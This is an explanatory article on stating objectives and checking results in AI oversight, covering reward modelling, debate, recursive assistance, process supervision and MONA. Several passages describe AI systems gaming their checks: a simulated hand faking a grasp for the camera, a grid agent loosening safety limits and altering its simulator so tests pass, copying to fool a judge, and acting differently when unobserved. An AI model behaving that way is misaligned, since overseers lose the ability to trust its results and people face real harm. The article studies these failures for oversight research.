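# Stating an Objective and Checking That It Was Met in AI Oversight

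## What it means to state an objective and to check a result

In AI oversight, stating an objective means saying which results count as success, and checking means finding out whether a particular result is one of them. Researchers also call these tasks specification and verification. A statement can be a formula, a written rule, a set of examples, or a procedure that includes a person's judgement. Someone who gives work to an AI system needs to state the objective somehow, and generally wants a check too, because a capable system can produce work that looks right but isn't. An objective can be easy to state and very hard to check, or the reverse. Proposals for overseeing capable systems differ a good deal in how much checking they require.

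### Three tasks

Factoring a large number is easy to state and easy to check. The task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is that number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit factors of a 270-digit number, which Weis found with the help of the AI model Claude. The search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (one graphics processor running for 30 years), according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). A computer can multiply the factors back together in a fraction of a second, and a person could do it on paper with about 18,000 single-digit multiplications.

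The check works just as well when nobody has reason to trust the person making the claim. In September 2026 the engineer Eric Lu posted a 130-digit factor of a similar number, RSA-260. He said little about his method beyond "good old paper and pencil", a claim that Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* treated as dubious and perhaps a joke. Anyone could still confirm the factor by doing the division.

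Many tasks have solutions that are easy to check but that nobody knows how to find quickly. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow imagines a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, but checking a proposed group requires looking up only 44,850 pairs. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. It was still open in December 2026, and Fortnow believes the answer is no.

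In a board game such as chess or Go, the claim that White can win from a certain position whatever Black does takes one sentence to state but is hard to check. A single finished game is easy to judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the Go program AlphaZero could reach superhuman strength by playing against itself precisely because a computer can easily tell who has won at the end. But the claim covers every game that could follow from the position. A proposed first move proves nothing without an answer to each of Black's replies, and then an answer to each reply after that. If Black has 30 replies available on every turn and the win is twenty turns away, there are more than 10²⁹ lines of play, and one overlooked reply could refute the claim. Nobody knows a short check that works for such games in general, although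 theorists have shown that a rival arguing Black's side can greatly reduce the judge's work.

It is hard to state what makes a letter tactful. Suppose a manager has to tell a long-serving colleague that the promotion went to someone else. The letter could thank the colleague, keep it brief and avoid dwelling on the winner's merits, and still sound cold. Yet most of the colleague's friends could judge within a minute of reading a draft whether it would do, though they might be wrong, since none of them is the colleague. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe this sort of difficulty in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They note that users often grasp a task only implicitly, and that some intentions may have no crisp formal statement, so a system would have to learn the objective from people's feedback, using what they call a reward model.

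### Where the distinction comes from

Software engineers made a similar distinction decades ago, between verification and validation. Lecture slides from UC Irvine, using definitions from a 1984 article by the engineer Barry Boehm, define verification as finding out whether the products of one phase of development fulfil the requirements from the previous phase. Validation is evaluating the software at the end of development for compliance with its requirements. The slides summarize verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

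The question about the right product fits its definition loosely, since software can meet every requirement and still be the wrong thing to have built. In the clearer account in Pezze and Young's textbook, verification compares descriptions of the system with one another and with the code, while validation compares the specification and the finished system with what people actually need. A report from the National Academies likewise ties verification to what someone specified and validation to operational goals. If a payroll program calculates overtime exactly as specified, but the specification omits night shifts, the program passes verification and fails validation.

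In AI oversight, verification means checking a result against the stated objective. Validation means testing whether that objective was the right one, and verification cannot replace it. This is true even in mathematics. Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, can confirm every step of a proof, but, as Gasarch (2026) warned in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, the theorem that somebody coded into Lean may not be the one they intended.

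Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, drew a comparable line for machine learning. They sorted accidents by what had gone wrong in the design, and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Sometimes the designer has written down the wrong objective. A robot that earns its reward only for tidying may knock over a vase because that is quicker, and a robot that earns it for seeing no mess may switch off its own cameras. Sometimes, though, the designer knows the correct objective, or at least has a way to evaluate it, such as asking a person, and cannot afford to do so often. The robot ought to throw out stray candy wrappers and put aside stray cellphones. Asking the office staff whether they have lost anything would serve as a check, but nobody wants to be asked ten times a day. Amodei and colleagues gave this problem the name scalable oversight.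 (They had a further group, in which the objective is fine and the learning goes wrong, through risky experiments or unfamiliar surroundings.)

For scalable oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mainly suggests evaluating a small share of a cleaning robot's work thoroughly and letting the robot learn signs of success that are easier to check for the rest. The robot might learn that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the thorough evaluation well, and later that looking for visible dirt works nearly as well with less effort. The paper predicts that such a robot would avoid hiding a mess under the rug, because visible dirt would then no longer predict the result of the thorough evaluation. That seems right as long as the thorough evaluation would find the mess, since otherwise the robot loses nothing by hiding it.

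The line between a wrong objective and a weak check is also less firm than the sorting suggests. A robot might cover a mess with a cloth so that its camera shows a clean floor. The objective was wrong if the designer stated it as "no mess visible to the camera". But if the designer stated it as "no mess" and used the camera to check it, the objective was fine and the robot fooled the check. The robot does the same thing in both cases, so whether the failure was in the objective or the check depends on what objective the designer set beforehand.

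### Who checks whom

Three parties come up often. The overseer is the person or trusted system that wants the objective met and has limited time and skill. The judge gives the verdict on a result. The overseer and the judge may be the same person, but a company that trains a model usually pays other people to judge or uses another model. The prover is a capable but not yet trusted system that tries to convince the judge of a claim. Lu was the prover when he posted his 130 digits, and everyone who did the division was a judge.

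The word "prover" comes from the theory of interactive proofs. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes these as exchanges in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier (the judge) that a statement is true. An exchange is complete if an honest prover can convince the judge of true claims, and sound if a dishonest prover can almost never convince the judge of a false one. A useful exchange needs both properties, because a judge could achieve completeness alone by approving everything, or soundness alone by rejecting everything.

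Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantify this for debates, in which two provers argue opposite sides. A true claim must pass with probability at least c and a false claim with probability at most s, where c is above one half and s is below it. Both bounds must hold even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. Repetition widens the gap between them. If c is 2/3 and s is 1/3, the majority verdict of 101 independent runs is wrong less than once in a thousand times. In the theory, the runs can be independent because each random judgement is a fresh draw. But a lawyer with a blind spot for indemnity clauses will miss the same clause in all 101 runs, so repetition won't correct the error.

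### An objective as a procedure that asks questions

Theorists use an oracle to bring human judgement into a mathematical definition. An oracle answers questions, but nobody can inspect how it works. It can stand for a person's judgement or, as Chen and colleagues note, for a large database such as the web.

With an oracle, one definition covers all of the tasks above. The right answer to a problem x is y = Mᴼ(x), the output of a procedure M that can put questions to the oracle O as it runs. In the model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, each question has a limited length and gets a yes or a no. For a language model, they interpret M as a set of rules and instructions in ordinary language, and O as human judgement together with outside feedback such as search results or sensor readings.

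Stating the objective then means specifying M and O. Checking the result means establishing that M gives y on x while using fewer resources than running M would. An overseer with enough resources to run M every time would not need a special checking method. The relevant resources are computing time and questions to O, and when O is a person, the questions are usually the greater burden.

Many tasks have more than one good answer, so the usual approach is to include the proposed answer in x and have M return yes or no. For factoring, M is then a single division and doesn't use O. For the forced win, M searches every line of play, also without O, which takes an infeasible amount of computation. For the letter, M is a single query to O about whether the letter is tactful.

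That last case is in a sense cheating, because it moves all the difficulty into O. Whoever chooses O has to decide whose judgement counts, and with how much time and information. A friend's reaction over coffee and the recipient's feelings a week later are different oracles, and they would accept different letters. The definition also counts whatever O accepts as correct. If O would accept a clause that later ruins the client, accepting it is the correct answer under that statement, and the engineers' question about the right product remains open.

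### The long contract

Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a language model that drafts laws and contracts, and Chen and colleagues reuse it. Every passage of a long contract must be acceptable, and deciding what is acceptable takes human judgement. M might ask O about each passage in turn and return yes only if every answer is yes.

If there are 400 passages and a lawyer needs ten minutes for each, running M takes about 67 hours. That might be tolerable for one important contract, but a developer training a model to write contracts needs thousands of such verdicts. Skimming is also dangerous. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite companies and governments that lost millions over misplaced commas.

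Choosing M takes some care even here, because two passages can each read well and still contradict each other. If M must also include a question about every pair of passages, the number of questions rises from 400 to 80,200. An overseer who drops the pairs to save money has changed the objective, and a contract that meets the cheaper objective may be one nobody wants because its passages contradict each other.

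An overseer can handle such a document in one of three ways. One is full checking, in which the judge goes through everything M goes through. This takes almost no time for the factors and the letter, but it takes the 67 hours for the contract.

Local checking uses a few small judgements in place of a judgement of the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues aim for a scheme in which a human rater sees a small, fixed number of sentences, whether the contract is ten pages long or a thousand. Picking passages at random works if faults are common. If 40 of a contract's 400 passages are bad, a rater who reads 20 at random will find at least one of them almost nine times in ten, but if only one passage is bad, the rater will find it one time in twenty.

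Chen and colleagues call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers change. Robustness makes this kind of spot check safe. The contract task is about as far from robust as a task can be, because one changed answer reverses the verdict. A local check can work there only if someone directs the judge to the right passage and the judge has some reason to believe that any problem would be in that passage.

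The remaining possibility is that nobody checks the particular answer. The overseer instead relies on some reason to trust the system that produced it, such as how its developers trained it. Someone still has to state the objective.

Proposals often mix these kinds of checking. Amodei and colleagues describe an office robot that gets a full check occasionally and none in between. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate scheme, people give local judgements during training. Once the models are in use, no human judges anything, and the answer stands unless the rival model points out a flaw.

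For each oversight scheme, we can ask what kind of checking it needs, at what stage, and how precisely the objective must be stated for the check to be useful. In the most familiar scheme, people review and score finished results. It works only if people can still check results fully as the work gets harder, which requires judging a result to be easier than producing it.

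## Whether judging a result is easier than producing it

Reward modelling is the standard way to train an AI system on people's verdicts. People repeatedly pick the better of two outputs, and developers fit a model that predicts those picks. They then train a second system to produce outputs the model scores highly, so nobody has to write down what good work is. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train systems that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. The systems never had access to the game's score, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the systems' interactions with the game or simulator.

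One simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same project, describes as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". An evaluator spent less than an hour choosing one video clip from each of about 900 pairs, while the robot practiced for about 70 simulated hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for a backflip by hand. The robot trained on that formula could flip too, but they thought it looked much less elegant.

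The evaluator only needed to know what a backflip looks like, not how to do one. If people can judge most work without knowing how to do it, they can supervise systems that are much more capable than they are. Researchers disagree about how much work can be judged this way.

### From comparisons to a trained system

The reward model, r, gives every output a number. Developers fit r so that the chance of a person preferring output a to output b is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

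P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores give an even chance, a one-point lead gives a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives 95%. To fit r, developers start with arbitrary scores and adjust the model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The penalty is about 0.05 if the model gave 95% to the clip the person chose and about 3 if it gave that clip only 5%, so confident mistakes change the scores the most.

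Because r is normally a neural network, it can also score outputs that nobody has compared. Developers train the second system by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to get high scores from r. The system's outputs change as it improves, so people keep comparing new pairs, especially where r's scores are least certain, and the developers keep refitting r. Leike and colleagues describe this as learning what to achieve separately from learning how to achieve it. For example, a Go player may win because of a move made an hour earlier. A judge who sees only the final position doesn't have to find that move, because the training process traces success back to its causes.

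The scores rank outputs but don't show whether any of them is good enough. Adding ten points to every score would leave all the predicted choices the same. Similarly, a lawyer may prefer one draft contract to another and still think neither is fit to sign.

Careless judges do limited damage. If judges compare the same two outputs, a and b, enough times, the gap between their scores settles at ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of choices that went to a. If a is clearly better but judges pick b by accident one time in five, the gap is ln 4, or about 1.4 points in favour of a. The accidents make the gap smaller, but a still scores higher, so a system that optimizes for high scores will still produce a. A mistake that all the judges make does much more damage.

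### How a fooled judge changes the objective

Leike and colleagues make one assumption about stating the objective and another about checking that it was met. They assume that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough, since most humans manage this with one another and machine learning can already learn fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between a cat and a dog, from enough labelled examples. For the check, they assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. "Easier" could mean that evaluation takes less labour, less effort or fewer insights.

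People can sometimes state an objective without being able to check that it was met, and the reverse also happens. Any chess player understands what it means for White to have a forced win, but checking a claim that White has one may be infeasible. A tactful letter to a colleague could be easier to check than to specify. The colleague's friends can judge any single draft in a minute, yet a model fitted to a few hundred of their choices may have learned only that they like short letters.

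In reward modelling, though, the statement of the objective and the check that it was met come from the same data. When a judge picks a over b, the choice is evidence both of what the judge wants and of which output came closer to it. There is no separate statement of the aim to check the choice against. So when a judge is fooled, a bad result gets through, and the developers also fit r to the mistake, making it part of the objective.

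In an example from OpenAI's post, researchers wanted a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked to the evaluators like a grasp although the hand was holding nothing. Suppose that this fake grasp and a real one look identical on film. Judges then choose between them at random, so p is one half and the gap in scores is ln 1, which is zero. More comparisons only make the estimate of zero more precise. The system gets the same score either way and will tend to settle on whichever is easier to learn. If the fake looks slightly steadier, so that judges choose it 55% of the time, its score is 0.2 points higher, and a system that fully maximizes r will fake the grasp every time.

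The office robot covered a mess with a cloth, and whether the objective or the check had failed depended on what its designer had set beforehand. The people who trained the robot hand had set nothing beforehand except their comparisons. They wanted a grasp, but the objective they conveyed was to produce what looked like a grasp from one position.

The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the evaluators judge depth. This improved the check and, with it, the objective. But someone had to notice the trick first. Noticing it is fairly easy in a simulator, because the program tracks where the hand and the object are, but a lawyer reading a contract has no such record of its true quality.

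A better view doesn't help when the judge lacks knowledge that the system has. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, called this the informed oversight problem. For example, a system that is supposed to write an original short story might copy an obscure one and change the names. The judge sees every word and may be a much better writer than the system, but won't recognize the copy without having read the source. The system needs to know only one book to copy from, while the judge might have to search a whole library to find it. If judges like the copied stories, r will reward copying. Even a judge who is cleverer than the system needs to find out what the system knows.

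Leike and colleagues accept that evaluating a result is not always easier than producing it, and give tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions, as the exception. Anyone can answer "yes", but checking that answer may take as much work as answering the question from scratch. They propose asking for an explanation as well, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

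The remedy works well when a system can point to compact evidence for its answer. If the question is whether some group of 300 Facebook users are all friends with one another, a system that answers yes can list them, but one that answers no has nothing comparable to show, as far as anyone knows. Similarly, a system can point to a loophole in a contract but not to the absence of one. The client usually wants to rely on the answer that there is no loophole.

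### Letting trained systems help the judge

Leike and colleagues did not expect unaided people to judge everything. Machine code is too technical for most people to evaluate, and the effects of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem come too late for them to judge. They proposed recursive reward modelling, in which developers first train a system, A₁, by ordinary reward modelling on tasks that people can evaluate alone. A₁ then helps people evaluate the outputs of a more capable system, A₂, which later helps with A₃, and so on.

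Leike and colleagues give the example of a system that writes a fantasy novel. Reading the novel for every verdict would be very slow, so helpers summarize the plot and character development, check the spelling and grammar, and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, so people can also judge how well the helpers do them. But the jobs have to cover everything that matters, because Leike and colleagues warn that the new system may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. (None of these jobs would catch a plot copied from another novel.) They suggest having one system propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for omissions.

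Five years later, Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) sorted tasks into levels. People can reliably judge level-one tasks by themselves. They can reliably judge level-two tasks with a trusted assistant trained on level one, and each further level needs an assistant trained on the level below. Leike put writing a large program on level two, because people overlook bugs but can usually confirm a bug that an assistant points out. However, confirming a bug may take an elaborate test, which could contain bugs of its own and require another assistant.

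Leike agreed with a member of the audience that level two alone would get people very far. He did not know how to tell when an assistant deserves trust at higher levels. A capable system might be better than its trainers at recognizing a task's level. It could notice that they cannot yet evaluate a task, and then act as if no one were checking.

Errors might also build up. If each level passes on a sound judgement 95% of the time and nothing later corrects an unsound one, the judgement is sound only about 60% of the time after ten levels. But if the helpers catch enough of one another's mistakes, it could stay reliable through any number of levels. Leike and colleagues call this an important open question. They write that if someone could bound the errors, one could argue that the whole chain is aligned by something like mathematical induction, from each level to the next. Every step of that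 argument would again assume that evaluating is easier than producing, since otherwise a helper's job is no simpler than the job it helps to judge.

### The analogy with P and NP

Leike thinks the premise that judging a result is easier than producing it holds very widely. He points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and that people can work out which smartphone they prefer without being able to build one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei also finds this asymmetry everywhere and expects AI to be much smarter at tasks whose results people can verify.

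Complexity theory seems to offer firmer support. In a round of reward modelling, the system proposes some x and a person checks whether x has a property φ. Leike and colleagues compare this to solving the formula ∃x φ(x), which means that φ holds for some x. If the check takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, the problem belongs to the class NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve outright in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that P and NP differ, and Leike and colleagues take this as support for their premise. If a helper responds with some y, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). Longer chains of helpers correspond to longer formulas, which can express nearly any statement that mathematicians care about.

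The conjecture that P differs from NP remains unproved, though Anthropic and OpenAI came closer on 23 November 2026, when each released a proof that two related classes, VP and VNP, differ. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes this as the algebraic analogue of P versus NP. The algebraic version concerns how many additions and multiplications a computer needs to evaluate certain polynomials.

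In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P differs from NP at 96% after the news. He had earlier lowered it from 97% to 95%, when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard problem in NP takes exponentially long to solve. The refutation also bears on the premise, because the gap in difficulty between solving that problem and checking a solution is smaller than many theorists had assumed.

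A proof that P differs from NP would give limited support to the premise that judging a result is easier than producing it. NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the proof would show that some of these problems are hard to solve but would not cover work that has no easy check. It would also concern the hardest cases of each problem, and everyday work may contain few of those.

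A commenter on a 2024 essay by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that most real-world problems are outside NP. Someone who wants the refrigerator that is best by their own long-term values cannot write down a test that only the best refrigerator would pass. Another commenter replied that choosing a refrigerator isn't a problem in the complexity theorist's sense, because nobody can describe a computation that would solve it, even very slowly. That seems right, and it means that the difficulty is partly in stating the objective, which P and NP don't address.

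### Programs, ciphers and refrigerators

Checking can even be harder than producing, because the producer can choose an easy case while the checker has to handle whatever is submitted. Suppose someone asks for a computer program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops. Writing one that prints "hello" takes a few seconds, but no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts. In software security, a careful programmer can likewise stick to methods they understand well, but a reviewer has to deal with whatever code a contractor sends, including any weakness the contractor deliberately hid in a small part of it.

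Defenders of the premise reply that an overseer can refuse hard cases. If a program searches for a number with some property and stops only when it finds one, the overseer can reject it and ask for a program that obviously halts, or for a proof that this one does. This answers the halting example, and the overseer loses little by it as long as some good solutions are also easy to judge. Refusing hard cases helps less when the judge is confident but wrong. The people who watched the robot hand saw what looked like a grasp, so the case did not seem hard to judge.

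Defenders also point out that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has found it, and AI systems can find flaws. In software, anyone who doubts that a weakness is real can watch someone exploit it. Critics answer that confirming one flaw after another never establishes that none remain. They add that juries are notoriously unreliable even though each side has a lawyer to point out the other's errors. Defenders ask for an example of a weakness in real software that is hard to confirm even after someone has explained it. Critics reply that people would rarely notice such weaknesses if they existed. That is true, but people could still look for flaws that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm.

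Cryptography has examples for both sides. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, as Leike acknowledged, while anyone can verify a digital signature that they could not forge. Critics put more weight on AES, the encryption standard that the US government adopted in 2001. They argue that designing AES took less work than learning how to judge it. Before cryptographers could pick a good cipher from a list of candidates, they had to learn what makes a cipher weak, which took years of discovering new kinds of attack. Even now, no one has proved AES secure, and people trust it because attacks on it have failed.

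Defenders reply that recognizing an attack is still easier than inventing one. The case of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, fits both arguments. Experts had reviewed it for two years without seeing that it was weak when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved its key strength, as Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). Yet HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026), so confirming the attack apparently did not take them long. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), hopes that such attacks will eventually give people real confidence in the mathematical problems that new schemes depend on.

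Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, draws the opposite lesson from shopping to Leike's. If he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually expect to find faults that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them when he bought it, so the manufacturer had no reason to spend money on fixing them. He and Christiano had earlier argued about single-hose portable air conditioners, which blow hot air out of the window and so pull warm outside air into the home through every gap. The owner feels a cold breeze in front of the machine and is satisfied. Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend) to miss problems in the same way, because they don't know what to look for.

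Sometimes people can see that an outcome is bad but not whose work was at fault. A comment on Wentworth's essay gives the example of a hundred workers who each make one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. If the product fails, the worker who made a connector doesn't know whether it caused the failure, and finding out would be a large project in itself.

Another commenter, by contrast, looked into popular household products and mostly found clever ideas. Defenders of the premise have a more basic objection, which is that they claim judging is easier than producing, and a refrigerator's hidden faults show only that judging isn't easy. A buyer who missed the faults would hardly do better by building a refrigerator from scratch. This is a convincing answer to the shopping argument.

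Even if judging a result is easier than producing it, that may not be enough for safety. If people need to be sure that a system isn't deceiving them and they can't tell, it helps little that building the system themselves would have been even harder. How much this matters depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. A judge who catches nineteen faults in twenty is good enough for delegating most ordinary work, but not work where the one missed fault would be fatal. Wentworth is sure that checking is generally hard, but even he thinks there is a significant chance that people will successfully hand over most alignment research to AI.

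### Judging research

Leike makes the same proposal in his talk, which is to train AI systems to do alignment research. He claims that such research, like academic research in general, is easier to evaluate than to produce. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in an essay on automating alignment research that this depends on the kind of research.

Some experimental alignment research measures a specific quantity, such as how often a model cheats on its tests, and evaluators can see whether the number improves. Much of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science, and evaluators have to ask whether an experiment was well designed, what else could explain the result and what it predicts about the next experiment. These questions are fuzzier, but Carlsmith thinks scientists have a fairly strong record of answering them, because they keep using experiments and mathematics to correct their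 mistakes. He expects people to judge experimental alignment research about as well as they judge physics or biology.

He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, where people can only think and argue because no experiment or proof can show who is right. Philosophy and forecasts of the distant future are examples, and people have disagreed about them for a very long time. In alignment research, he includes theories of what an agent is, accounts of how AI might become dangerous, and early proposals for oversight that were untestable at the time. One of his examples is the 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues, so the case for relying on evaluation was itself hard to evaluate. Such ideas can become testable as AI improves, and by 2023 Leike could report that model-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. Still, a commenter on Wentworth's essay found it funny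 that so many smart people disagree about whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers.

Carlsmith would automate experimental alignment research first, then use it to test ways of evaluating other alignment research. He is cautiously optimistic that experimental work can produce an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, without major conceptual advances that people could assess only by argument. If he is wrong, people may need a lot of AI help with conceptual questions before they have a system they can trust to give it.

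When researchers judge a colleague's conceptual work, they usually have reason to believe that the colleague was trying to get things right and not just writing whatever would please a reviewer. Carlsmith notes that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system, in which case the same paper needs closer scrutiny when a system wrote it. He suggests studying how systems behave when they move from work that people can check to work that they can't, and using tools that examine what goes on inside them.

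## Judging the steps instead of the result

Process supervision means rewarding the steps an AI system takes and not only its final result. It suits an overseer who can't tell whether a result is good but can say what a good step looks like. Suppose a user asks a system whether iron supplements would help them, and it answers yes. The user can't check that answer just by looking at it, but they could check whether the system searched for relevant studies, kept the randomized trials, threw out studies of people unlike the user, and summarized the rest fairly. The example comes from Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), whose post *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* explains why their research organization, Ought, wanted to build AI systems this way.

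### The case for supervising the process

People often trust work before they have seen any results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding them. Archaeologists can't observe when the first stone tools were made, but they can date a tool from the magnetism of minerals in the surrounding sediment, and they trust the date because they trust the reasoning. Stuhlmüller and Byun want people to be able to trust AI systems on the same basis. People would divide a long task into short ones that each make sense alone, then supervise each one with demonstrations or feedback. A system that advises a business would learn from decisions that a well-informed supervisor approved beforehand, rather than from the profits that followed.

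One reason to judge the steps is that results often come too late to learn from. A company can find out almost at once whether a video kept someone watching, but it has to wait thirty years to score a thirty-year forecast. Systems that learn only from results will therefore get good at holding attention well before they get good at policy or long-range planning.

The other reason is safety. A system that learns from results has an incentive to raise whatever measure of success its developers use. If corrupting a sensor is easier than doing the job, a capable enough system will eventually do that, but it gains nothing by doing so if developers don't reward it for the measure.

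Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that an overall score is very tempting. A team that tracks one can nearly always raise it by adjusting all the parts of a system together, but the parts then stop doing the jobs people gave them. In both computer vision and language processing, researchers began with structured systems, and systems trained end to end later beat them. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that a process-based system might protect itself by rejecting changes that blurred the roles of its parts, but a reader asked why its maintainers would add such a rule when they were under pressure to improve the score. A commenter on Ought's post objected that human supervision is scarce and might do more good if people used it to specify the outcome better.

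### How much information a safe objective needs

A theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) bears on that last objection. It concerns a designer who gives an agent an objective, r̂, that scores every outcome. This objective only approximates the function r*, which represents the designer's real preferences. The agent learns how the world works and then acts to maximise r̂.

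Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two ignorant ones. The first knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes, so it is useless but mostly harmless. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. The second understands the world thoroughly but pursues an arbitrary objective. It is far more dangerous because it can rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They set a safety threshold between these two agents' levels of performance and call any performance below it catastrophic.

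The theorem gives the least information that r̂ must contain about r* if a fully capable agent is to reach the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left side is the mutual information, which is the number of bits that r̂ reveals about r*. The designer has to supply at least that many, whether as code, written rules or comparisons. On the right, V† is the safety threshold. V̄ is the average true value of what a capable agent brings about under the best arbitrary objective, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of that value. D is a measure of how far apart two probabilities are, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

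D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Finally, p describes how attainable outcomes are. Each outcome has an average chance, across the ways the world might be, of being brought about by an agent that knows which way the world is and aims for that outcome. The value of p is the highest of these averages.

A simplified case from the paper, with made-up numbers added, helps explain the formula. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million will turn out to be attainable, and the designer wants a safe outcome 90% of the time. If the designer knew which outcomes were attainable, directing the agent to a safe one would take about 8.5 bits. Picking out one item in a thousand takes about ten bits, and tolerating some failures saves a little. But the designer has to write r̂ without knowing which outcomes are attainable.

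Suppose the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group that r̂ ranks highest, so r̂ must rank a safe outcome highest in nearly every group. This takes 8.5 bits per group. Knowing which outcomes are safe in one group doesn't help with another, so the total is 8.5 million bits.

A person's choice between two outputs supplies at most one bit, so this designer would need at least 8.5 million choices. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900. But 8.5 million bits is only about a megabyte, and Marklund and colleagues expect the real figures to be vastly larger. For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome is the entire future record of requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify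 millions or billions of outcomes.

In one example, an agent runs the software for an electricity grid, and its objective rewards few outages and good results on simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

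The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. It treats the values of different outcomes as independent, so someone who learns that one outcome is terrible learns nothing about any other. Human preferences are related, since anyone who objects to a blackout on Monday will object to one on Tuesday. Another version of the theorem groups similar outcomes into known clusters, each with a single value, and defines p as the attainability of the most attainable cluster. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances.

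That is plausible for small clusters. But a cluster as broad as "the grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt" might be attainable in half of all the ways the world could be, and then 1/p is only 2. The theorem takes the clusters as given, so it doesn't show whether a designer could convey such a broad one to an agent.

The problem also depends on the designer fixing the objective in advance and the agent maximizing it fully. Marklund and colleagues suggest relaxing either condition. The agent could keep asking the designer about doubtful outcomes, or developers could limit how hard it optimizes. They prove that if developers limit optimization by the right amount, even very few bits can, under a mild condition, produce an agent that does better than an uninformed one, though the proof doesn't show how much better.

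Process supervision differs from both remedies. The theorem covers what Marklund and colleagues call consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent reached them. They contrast these with deontological objectives, which score actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people. The theorem therefore gives an overseer a reason to look for an alternative to scoring outcomes, such as scoring actions, but it doesn't show that supervising steps is safe. Scoring actions also requires the designer to know more about the task. A designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but needs some idea of which steps would help in order to sensibly approve them.

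### Rewarding one step at a time

Even if an overseer scores every step, an agent may learn to take one step because it makes a later step easier to fake. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes this incentive. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for the rewards that follow it. At step i, the agent learns to maximize

r(i) + γ r(i+1) + γ² r(i+2) + …

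where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It sets γ to zero and adds another term, so that the agent maximizes

r(i) + A(i)

Here A(i) is how much the overseer expects the action to help with the rest of the task. The overseer has to judge this without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training teaches it only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

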